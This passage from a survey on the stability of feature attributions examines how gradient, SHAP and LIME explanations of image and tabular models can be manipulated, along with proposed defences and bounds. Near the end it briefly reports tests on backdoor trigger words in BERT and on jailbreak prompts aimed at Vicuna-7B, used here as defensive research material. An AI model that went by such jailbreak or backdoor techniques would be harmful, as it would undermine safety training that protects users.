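D measures how much the explanation has changed. In the top-k attack, D is the negative of the total attribution of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. In the centre attack, D is the distance that the heat map's centre of mass has moved. The search takes 300 steps of half a brightness level each, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and returns the image with the largest D among those whose predicted label stayed the same.

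Searching for a small perturbation that changes a gradient explanation requires the derivative of the explanation, which is itself a derivative. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero inside every linear piece, so the search has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, and the resulting image still changed the explanation when they gave it to the original network.

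Ghorbani and colleagues tested saliency maps, Integrated Gradients with 100 points, and DeepLIFT under perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels, with random noise of the same size as a control. Their main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network. A second experiment used 750 CIFAR-10 images and a network they trained themselves to 73% accuracy. They compared the explanations before and after perturbation by Spearman's correlation and by the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels, or the top 100 on CIFAR-10.

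The two attacks did similar damage on both scores, and much more than the random control. Explanations already changed significantly at a budget of 2. Integrated Gradients was the most robust against both attacks and against noise, on both datasets. The paper plots the averages for each budget but doesn't give a number for how much better Integrated Gradients did.

Integrated Gradients isn't more stable than the simple gradient on every network. In Kamath and colleagues' random-noise test on a ResNet-50, it kept fewer of its top pixels than the simple gradient did. Explanations were more stable on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, as the argument about image size predicts, but the two experiments used different networks, so image size may not be the only cause.

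### Forging a chosen explanation

The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues mostly scramble an explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new explanation looks like. They used gradient descent to find an altered image x + δ that minimises

‖φ(x + δ) − target‖² + γ × ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

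The first term moves the heat map closer to the target, and the second keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values. The parameter γ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In one example, a picture of a dog received the heat map of a cat.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 random ImageNet images on VGG-16, a standard image network, for each of six explanation methods. These included the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the units. For every method, the new heat maps closely resembled their targets. No image changed class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to scramble, but it still gives no protection against a patient attacker. The experiment measured how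 similar the images looked rather than fixing ε, so its results can't be compared directly with those for the perturbation budgets above.

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how far such an attack can go in a softplus network. All the inputs with the same output as x form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attack that preserves the output moves along this surface, so the gradient's direction can turn only as fast as the surface bends. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1 and d is the length of the shortest route along the surface, then

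‖n(x + δ) − n(x)‖ ≤ |λ| × d ≤ β × C × d

Here λ is the largest absolute curvature of the surface near x, and C depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum.

The inequality suggests two reasons why the attack succeeds. A surface with many folds can make d much longer than the straight-line distance between two images, so images that look identical may be far apart along the surface. The upper limit also grows with β, and a ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β, for which there is no limit. The inequality applies only to the plain gradient, and because it gives only an upper limit, it can't be used to predict how much a given explanation will change.

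### What averaging does and what it costs

Based on the proof, Dombrowski and colleagues propose a remedy called β-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy in which softplus with a β of about 1 replaces every ReLU. Lowering β restored the original heat maps of manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. The researchers tested this with 100 attacks per method, and smoothed explanations resembled the attacker's target much less than unsmoothed ones did.

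SmoothGrad gave about the same protection as β-smoothing. For a network with one ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and bell-shaped noise of a width close to 1.7/β. For the maximum function, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 corresponds to β ≈ 12, and both give x₁ a share of 0.53 at A. In deeper networks, the two methods' explanations only look similar. β-smoothing needs less computation because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input.

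Integrated Gradients instead averages gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, so a small change to the input moves most points on the line by even less. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) with a baseline of 0, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, but the Integrated Gradients attribution rises only from 0 to 0.01, because the unit is off along almost all of the line.

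This protection depends on the line crossing many borders at different points. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient is constant along any straight line out from zero. Averaging gradients from a zero baseline therefore has no effect, and Integrated Gradients reduces to Gradient × Input. The maximum function can be written as such a network, which is why Integrated Gradients switched as completely as the gradient did between A and B.

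The effect of averaging on faithfulness depends on its width. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity results showed that modest smoothing can make an explanation both steadier and more faithful, but wider smoothing gives the correct gradient of a different function. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues raised this objection, asking whether β-smoothing explains a different network and how it would perform in tests that remove the highest-ranked pixels and track accuracy. The paper's measurements partly support the objection. As β falls, the heat maps differ more from those of the original gradient and come to resemble LRP maps.

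*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) identifies one way a softplus copy drifts from the original. ReLU outputs 0 for an input of 0, but softplus outputs log(2)/β, and a chain of n softplus units outputs log(n + 1)/β. With β = 1 and 16 units in a row, an input of 0 gives 2.8 instead of 0. Subtracting log(2)/β from each unit's output removes this drift, and Srinivas and colleagues built that correction into their networks.

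### An attack without access to the weights

The attacks of 2017 and 2019 need the network's weights and hundreds of steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, published a one-step attack in November 2025 that uses only the predictions and explanations a system returns:

1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely for the image.
2. From a collection of images, take one that the model assigns to that class with very high confidence.
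3. Request its explanation and select the top share k of the positively attributed pixel values.
4. Blend those values into the same positions of the original image, with a weight of α for the new values and 1 − α for the old.

If the model classifies a picture as a dog but gives some probability to cat, the attack adds a faint trace of the most cat-like pixels from another photograph, scaled by α. Nothing in the procedure forces the label to stay the same, so the attack relies on a small α to preserve it.

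Pesce and colleagues tested saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP on ImageNet. DeepLIFT SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines, so it belongs to SHAP by name but works by propagating scores back through the network. They didn't test LIME or KernelSHAP. They used two networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their score is the total absolute change in the attributions as a percentage of the original total, and it can exceed 100%. The control was Gaussian noise. These are the results for α = 0.06:

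| Explanation | Network | Attack, k = 1% | Noise, k = 1% | Attack, k = 10% | Noise, k = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | ResNet-18 | 34.0% | 30.3% | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-18 | 21.8% | 25.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18 | 17.8% | 21.8% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| Saliency | ViT-B/16 | 37.2% | 16.6% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | ViT-B/16 | 23.8% | 8.2% | 62.4% | 25.1% |
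| DeepLIFT SHAP | ViT-B/16 | 45.4% | 21.6% | 109.3% | 56.3% |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that their attack significantly outperforms noise at equal α. This is clearly true on the transformer, where the attack did roughly two to three times as much damage. The advantage is small on ResNet-18, and noise did more damage than the attack to Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP when few pixels were changed. The noisy images were also more similar to the originals by the paper's own measure.

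The attack also disturbed the predictions more than noise did. With k = 10% and α = 0.06, it changed the model's confidence in its original class by 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for noise. The score has a weakness because it doesn't rescale the attributions, so a heat map that kept its shape but doubled in strength would count as a 100% change.

The table offers no consistent ranking of the methods. With k = 10%, DeepLIFT SHAP changed least on ResNet-18 and most on the transformer.

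### Training networks whose gradients are steadier

Smoothing an explanation does not change the network, which Ghorbani and colleagues identify as the source of the fragility. They suggested limiting the network's non-linearity during training.

Several early training methods targeted the attributions directly. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) penalises the largest total attribution that Integrated Gradients assigns to the change between a training image and any neighbour within ε. IGR, from *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity for Attribution Protection* (2022), instead penalises the angle between the attributions of an image and those of its perturbed version. The same paper found that ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its predictions on attacked images, protected attributions less well than methods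 designed to do so. With IGR added, adversarial training protected them as well as those methods did.

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) also outperformed adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 12 brightness levels. These three papers tested their networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on Integrated Gradients. The penalties in *Robust Attribution Regularization* and IGR also use Integrated Gradients, so good results on this test are weak evidence about other explanations.

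Srinivas and colleagues reduced curvature throughout the network by using softplus units whose sharpness, β, is learned and penalised during training, and by limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. Their measure of curvature divides the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, because otherwise a network could look less curved merely by having smaller gradients. For small steps, the proportional change in the gradient is at most about this normalised curvature times the length of the step. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, average curvature fell from 271 to 70, and to 25 with an added penalty on the gradient's length, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. At these averages, a step of length 0.001 could change the gradient by up to about 27% in the ordinary network and 2.5% in the flattest one. The measured gradients were about ten times steadier,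 but they tested this only with random noise. Their adversarial attacks targeted the predictions, not the explanations.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the network's feature maps after an early layer. For each dataset, they compared three networks, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and blurring. They tested plain gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. Each cell below gives the results for the three networks in that order. For relative output stability, lower is better. The faithfulness score is higher when removing the top-ranked pixels reduces accuracy faster.

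| Dataset | Accuracy, % | Relative output stability, gradient | Relative output stability, Integrated Gradients | Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

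Under Gaussian noise, adversarial training made the heat maps more stable, and blurring made them more stable still. Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training worsens relative output stability and that blurring reverses this, but in this table the reversal is only partial, since ordinary training has the best value in all six comparisons. Part of the worsening may come from the score itself, which divides by the change in the logits. An adversarially trained network's logits tend to change less under a perturbation, which gives a higher, and therefore worse, score even if the attribution is no less stable.

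The blurred networks are 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. But 65 graduate students rated their trust in the classification at 3.14 out of 5 on average when they saw heat maps from the blurred networks, and 2.02 when they saw heat maps from the ordinary ones. The examples came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the blurred networks were about ten points less accurate, so a cleaner heat map can increase trust in a less accurate model. The study did not test any attacks on explanations, and according to the study, it is unclear whether the results extend to LIME and SHAP.

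A cheaper approach came in May 2026 from Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They raised the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Large steps tend to throw the weights out of narrow valleys in the training loss, so training settles in flatter regions where small changes to the weights matter little. Flatness in the weights has consequences for the inputs, because a network's first layer multiplies the two together. If W is that layer's weight matrix, then

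W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²) x

so any change δ to the input has the same effect as a certain change to the weights. A network that tolerates small changes to its weights should therefore tolerate small changes to its input. The paper's proof that a higher learning rate lowers input curvature rests on idealised conditions, including a smooth loss and training close to convergence.

The experiments measured the largest change in the gradient's direction that an attack could find, with a penalty for changing the prediction. The score runs from 0 to about 2, and lower is better. The networks trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

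| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 attack score | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
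| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation explicitly searches for flat regions. If the penalty is negligible, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees in the gradient, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The higher learning rate achieved this without slowing training, while the penalty on the input gradient made training about four times slower. Results varied widely between images: the ordinary ResNet's mean score of 0.61 had a standard deviation of 0.5. The transformer could improve only a little.

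In the last row, replacing ReLU with softplus in the trained ResNet gave perfectly stable gradients but 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. For β-smoothing, Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions and use the softplus copy only for explanations, so their method loses no accuracy. But the softplus copy may no longer work as a classifier, so its explanations may not be faithful to the ReLU network.

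The attack in this study may also make the ReLU networks' explanations look more stable than they are. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the search a non-zero second derivative without replacing ReLU with softplus. That derivative reflects only the curvature of the final probability step, not the jumps in the gradient where ReLUs switch on or off, so the search may miss changes to the explanation that the earlier attacks would find.

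Mehrpanah and colleagues tested five other gradient-based explanations, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but not LIME or SHAP. They also tested explanations that read a transformer's attention weights, which record how strongly each patch of the image draws on the others. The higher learning rate didn't reliably help these attention-based explanations and could make them less stable, because it concentrated the attention on fewer patches and left more room for an attack to shift it.

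## Why LIME and SHAP explanations change under small perturbations

LIME and the model-agnostic forms of SHAP feed the model altered copies of the input and calculate the attribution from its predictions. They don't use the model's gradient, so an abrupt change in the gradient need not affect them. Their explanations change for other reasons. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists small input changes, the way LIME alters its copies, random sampling and the model itself as causes of instability. It notes that a user who sees two different explanations can't tell which cause is responsible.

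### Differences between two runs on the same input

LIME draws a new random set of altered inputs each time it runs. If a researcher explains x once and x + δ once, the difference between the attributions combines the real effect of δ with sampling error. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. For the idealised LIME explanation of max(x₁, x₂) at A, the difference in x₁'s attribution between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.12 with 50 samples, 0.04 with 500 and 0.01 with 5,000. The real change from A to B is 0.06, so a test with 50 samples would mostly measure sampling error.

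Agarwal and colleagues found the same effect in small neural networks trained on bankruptcy and online-shopping data. They moved each input to ten random neighbours and recorded the largest change in the attribution. That change shrank towards zero as they raised the number of samples, so most of the apparent instability at low sample counts was sampling error. Reusing the same random draws for both inputs would also remove much of this error from the comparison.

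The number of features also matters. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. They compared several ways of dividing a page into the regions that LIME masks. Two of them, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. The others use a plain grid, the text boxes found by character-recognition software, or both. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between runs and an insertion score, which is higher when restoring the top-ranked regions to a blacked-out page raises the model's confidence sooner.

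| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to using fewer regions and to matching them to the page's structure. The number of regions seems to matter more for agreement between runs, since the most consistent explanations came from a coarse grid that ignores the page's content, and agreement fell steadily as the grid became finer. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same samples. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of features for idealised LIME, but only with the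 logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 test images with fixed superpixels and found high agreement between the rankings, with an average Kendall's W of 0.889 (0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The score covers only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, which are easier to rank consistently than the rest, so it isn't comparable with the correlations in the table.

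KernelSHAP has sampling error when it evaluates only some of the possible sets of features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) notes that this error is zero once the method has evaluated every set. Four features give only 14 sets besides the empty and full ones, and *Shapley Values* (2025) used an example of this size to measure KernelSHAP's error over 1,000 repetitions. A method that never repeats a set reaches the exact answer after 14 draws, whereas one that can repeat sets only approaches it. When there are too many sets to evaluate them all, *shapr* (2025) describes a less computationally intensive improvement, which is to evaluate the complement of every set drawn. This reduces the variance significantly.

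### LIME's kernel width and its regions

Drawing more samples makes LIME's runs agree, but it doesn't determine how large a neighbourhood the explanation should describe. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* tested LIME on synthetic data with eight features. A known decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and within each region three features decided the label. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region. The top three features varied between runs. With the default sampling distance, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions, and in several regions it missed those that decided the label. When the researchers sampled ten times closer to one of the inputs, LIME recovered its three local features.

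The same study found mixed results on real data. In 50 runs on a model of criminal risk scores, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including age and the number of prior offences. For one newsgroup post, it selected the same words every time, but for others the words could differ between runs. Sampling error therefore depends on the model and the input as well as on LIME's settings.

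A wider neighbourhood generally gives a steadier explanation but can hide local behaviour, as more noise does in SmoothGrad. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that there is no settled rule for choosing the width because a strongly curved decision boundary calls for a narrow neighbourhood, but the curvature varies from place to place and users rarely know it in advance. Tuning the width by running LIME many times takes a lot of computation.

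For tabular data, LIME sorts numeric features into bins by default, which causes another kind of jump. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that two inputs in the same bins receive the same explanation, given enough samples, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin edge may receive completely different ones. If a bin edge for income lies at $50,000, applicants who earn $49,990 and $50,010 can get different explanations even if the model treats them almost identically, and making the model smoother doesn't prevent this.

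The division of an image into regions also limits what LIME can find. Many documents in Telnoff and colleagues' dataset carry identification codes that reveal their type, and networks often rely on these codes instead of the content. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME ranked the code first on 15 when it used text boxes as regions. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC regions placed the code among the top five only 5 times, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the surrounding background, so running LIME with more samples would not have solved the problem.

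SLIC and Quickshift draw region boundaries from pixel colours, so a small perturbation can also change the regions. The attributions before and after the perturbation then refer to different features. Researchers can avoid this by using the original image's regions or a fixed grid for both explanations.

### A case where SHAP is the unstable method

SHAP was much steadier than the gradient on max(x₁, x₂), but it can be less steady when a model's output jumps. Let f(x₁, x₂) be 1 if x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree with two splits can compute this function. The baseline is (0, 0), and the input moves from (1.01, 1.50) to (0.99, 1.50). The prediction is 1 at both points because x₂ exceeds 1.

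To calculate the SHAP values, the model has to make a prediction for each set of features:

| Features present | Model's input before the move | Output | Model's input after the move | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1.01, 0) | 1 | (0.99, 0) | 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 1.50) | 1 | (0, 1.50) | 1 |
| Both | (1.01, 1.50) | 1 | (0.99, 1.50) | 1 |

Before the move, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so the SHAP values are (0.5, 0.5). After the move, x₁ adds nothing in either order and x₂ always adds 1, so the values are (0, 1). The attribution moves by 0.71 in L2 distance after a step of 0.02, a ratio of 35. The ratio has no upper limit, because the same change occurs however close the two inputs are to the line x₁ = 1.

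| Method | Attribution at (1.01, 1.50) | Attribution at (0.99, 1.50) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, any σ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Idealised LIME, σ = 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 0.000) |
| Idealised LIME, σ = 0.5 | (0.127, 0.238) | (0.127, 0.246) |

The gradient and the narrow version of LIME are almost perfectly stable, but they don't show which feature produced the prediction. The function is flat around both points, and x₂ would have to fall by 0.5 before the output could change. SHAP's jump reflects a real difference in the model's behavior, because x₁ alone could raise the output from its baseline value before the move but not after it. A stability score would penalize SHAP for this correct change.

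With σ = 0.5, LIME is stable and informative. Its samples reach the region where both features are below 1, so it gives some weight to each feature, and the weights barely change. But it describes the average effect of fairly large changes and doesn't show that x₁ has just crossed a threshold.

### Baselines and inputs unlike the training data

The jump in SHAP's attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 1.2), the model returns 1 at the baseline itself. Both attributions are then 0 at both points, and SHAP is as stable and uninformative as the gradient.

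KernelSHAP often uses many background rows instead of one baseline. The exact result is the average of the attributions that each row would give as the only baseline. If half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (0, 1.2), the attribution changes from (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 0.5). A random selection with different proportions of these rows would change the attribution even for the same input.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation on real data. They kept each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP with five random selections of 100 background rows. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a loan-default dataset with ten features, two runs on the same applicant ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. Because KernelSHAP evaluated all 1,024 sets of features, these differences came from the choice of background rows. Results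 were much steadier on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs, compared with 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit.

The attributions themselves moved little in L2 distance, even on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had attributions of similar size, so small shifts could change their order. The ranking could be unstable even when the model's confidence in its prediction was high.

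Replacing the random rows with 100 representatives of clusters in the training data, a method called K-Means, greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the resulting explanations often differed from the one produced with the whole training set as background. Hwang and colleagues measured this difference in the top three features for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit. It exceeded their threshold in 89% of comparisons for K-Means and 6% for random rows.

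In the step example, SHAP's attribution jumps because the model's output differs between (1.01, 0) and (0.99, 0), two artificial inputs far from the one being explained. If x₂ were always about 0.5 larger than x₁ in real data, both points would be off-manifold, meaning that they wouldn't resemble any training example. Training doesn't directly constrain a model's output at such points, so two equally accurate models could give different outputs there. LIME for tabular data can also produce off-manifold points because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes, the original version samples each feature separately.

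Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove how much off-manifold points can affect feature attributions. If two classifiers agree on every real input, but 30% of the filled-in inputs for a set S are unrealistic, their outputs on that 30% could differ by as much as 1, and their values of v(S) by up to 0.3. The two models could then receive different explanations for the same predictions.

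SHAP can instead fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones, an approach called conditional removal. If x₂ is always about 0.5 larger than x₁, SHAP would fill in x₂ as about 1.5 on both sides of the threshold. The model would return 1 both times, so the jump would disappear. But conditional removal requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which can introduce errors.

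Filling hidden parts of an image with more realistic content doesn't necessarily improve agreement between runs. *Inpainting Insights* also tested two LIME variants, LILI and LIME-G, that fill these parts with generated content. Average agreement was 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME.

### Stability limits for smooth models

Several papers prove that an explanation can't change much if the model is smooth enough. For idealised LIME, the proof depends on its equivalence with SmoothGrad. If a is a random point from a Gaussian centred on x, a result called Stein's lemma states that

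covariance of aᵢ and f(a) = σ² × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at a

Dividing both sides by σ² gives idealised LIME's coefficient on the left and SmoothGrad's attribution on the right. Agarwal and colleagues state this equivalence for any function, but Stein's lemma doesn't hold for functions with jumps, so the equivalence doesn't extend to decision trees. This is also why SmoothGrad and LIME with σ = 0.5 differ in the step example.

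If the gradient's L2 length never exceeds G, Agarwal and colleagues state that both methods satisfy

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ G/(2σ) × ‖x − x′‖₂

The bound uses the L2 norm for both the attributions and the inputs, although the paper's experiments plot L1 distances. Its constant is too small because the proof uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions where it should use the integral of the absolute difference between their densities, which is twice as large. Correcting this doubles the constant to G/σ. The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample to the stated bound. Its G is 1, so the limit would be 0.5/σ, but SmoothGrad's attribution changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero.

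With the corrected constant, doubling the width of the neighbourhood halves the largest possible change, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of features. Like the equivalence, the limit applies to expected attributions, not to ordinary LIME.

For SHAP, Lin and colleagues use the model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the L2 change in input. Their proof has three main steps when SHAP fills in missing features from a fixed baseline or background data:

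1. Moving the input from x to x′ changes only the features that are present in S, so v(S) changes by at most L × ‖x − x′‖₂.
2. Each SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that amount.
3. Combining M features in an L2 distance multiplies the limit by at most √M.

The result is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2√M × L × ‖x − x′‖₂

The step function has no finite L, so this bound does not limit the ratio in the example. A continuous version that rises from 0 to 1 as the larger feature goes from 0.99 to 1.01 has L = 50. The bound then allows a ratio of up to 141, four times the actual ratio of 35.

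With conditional removal, L becomes L + 2BR, where B is the model's largest absolute output and R limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change as the known ones change. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9, R can be set to 1.54, so L becomes L + 3.1 for a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1. Conditional removal therefore has a weaker guarantee against input changes, even though it removes the jump in the step example. Its guarantee is stronger when two models differ only on unrealistic inputs.

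These results help explain why gradients can be less stable than SHAP on neural networks. SHAP's bound only requires that the output not change too fast, which holds for ReLU networks even though their gradients change abruptly. Lin and colleagues also found that training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, made SHAP explanations more stable. They describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases.

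Khan and colleagues replace the strict Lipschitz condition with a probabilistic one, because a network may be smooth for most pairs of inputs but not all:

P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α

Here r is the largest distance at which two inputs count as neighbours, and α is the share of neighbouring pairs that may break the limit. With L2 distances, SHAP's attribution provably changes by at most 2√M × L × ‖x − x′‖ with probability at least 1 − β. The failure probability β can be larger than α because SHAP also uses inputs with missing features.

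If x₂ were above 1 in all real data, the step model would return 1 for every real input and look smooth, but SHAP values with a baseline of (0, 0) would still jump as x₁ crossed 1. So smoothness on real data alone doesn't guarantee stable SHAP explanations. The theorem assumes that the data distribution also covers inputs with missing features.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the measured stability was above the predicted minimum for all 84 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. Limiting L during training also made the explanations more stable. But the bounds didn't predict which method would be most stable. RISE, which scores a feature by the average output when it is present, has a limit half as large as SHAP's under the strict Lipschitz condition, yet it was less stable in their comparison.

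### A guarantee for ensembles that vote on partial inputs

A different kind of attack changes the predicted class while hiding the cause from the explanation. For example, an attacker could replace a few words in a review so that the model misclassifies it, while keeping those words ranked low in the explanation. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a guarantee against this attack for one type of model, the random subspace ensemble, which runs a base model on many random subsets of the input's features, each of the same size, and takes a majority vote.

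EnsembleSHAP scores a feature by how often the subsets that contain it vote for the winning class:

scoreᵢ = (1/M) × P(the base model predicts the winning class, given that the subset contains feature i)

The scores add up to the winning class's share of the vote. Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank the features in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, assuming the ensemble guesses at random when too few features remain to form a subset.

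If an attacker changes at most T features and the ensemble's prediction changes, the guarantee gives a minimum number of altered features that must appear among the e highest scores in the new explanation. This holds because an altered feature can change a vote only if the feature subset behind that vote contains it, so every vote the attacker gains for the new class also raises the score of at least one altered feature. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the attributions change, and it doesn't cover attacks that change the explanation while keeping the prediction. It becomes stronger when the explanation lists more features and weaker when the attacker can alter more features.

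EnsembleSHAP adds little computation because it reuses votes that the ensemble has already collected. It adds about 0.03 seconds per explanation, and calculating the guarantee brings the total to less than 0.5 seconds. The ensemble itself needs far more computation, with 1,000 base-model predictions per input in the main text-classification experiments and 10,000 in the tests of the guarantee. Running LIME on the ensemble with 1,000 altered inputs would require a million predictions.

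Wang and Jia tested the method with BERT, a language model, on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news articles (AG News). They deleted the 10% of words that each method ranked highest and measured how often the ensemble's prediction changed. A higher percentage suggests a more faithful explanation. The backdoor attack inserts trigger words that the model has learned to associate with a class, and the adversarial attack replaces words to cause an error. Each cell gives the results for SST-2, IMDb and AG News in that order.

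| Situation | EnsembleSHAP, % | Shapley values, % | LIME, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 36.5 / 60.0 / 17.5 | 32.0 / 30.0 / 15.0 | 12.5 / 6.0 / 2.0 |
| Backdoor attack | 40.0 / 81.0 / 73.5 | 38.0 / 52.0 / 72.5 | 8.0 / 12.0 / 20.5 |
| Adversarial attack | 68.0 / 98.0 / 90.5 | 60.0 / 84.5 / 85.0 | 10.0 / 28.0 / 20.0 |

EnsembleSHAP had the best result in all nine comparisons, though its lead over Shapley values was often small. It also had an advantage because Wang and Jia, to save computation, ran LIME and the Shapley method on the base model instead of the ensemble, so those methods explained a different classifier from the one in the deletion test.

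LIME did better in a second set of experiments, on prompts designed to make the language model Vicuna-7B ignore its safety training. The task was to find the words of the harmful request within each prompt. For the three types of prompt, 66%, 43% and 38% of the ten words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest belonged to the request. The corresponding figures were 65%, 34% and 33% for LIME and 65%, 31% and 14% for Shapley values.

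## Comparisons of SHAP and LIME on tabular data

Researchers often report that SHAP is steadier than LIME, and Conti and colleagues found the same when they ran both methods repeatedly on unchanged inputs. Tests that change the input give less consistent results.

### An attack that changes the prediction

*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, May 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on models that detect malicious traffic in networks of connected devices. It uses three public datasets. BoT-IoT comes from a simulated network, N-BaIoT from nine commercial devices infected with real malware, and Edge-IIoT from more than ten types of device, including low-cost sensors.

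The perturbations came from DeepFool, a prediction attack that looks for the shortest change that alters the predicted class:

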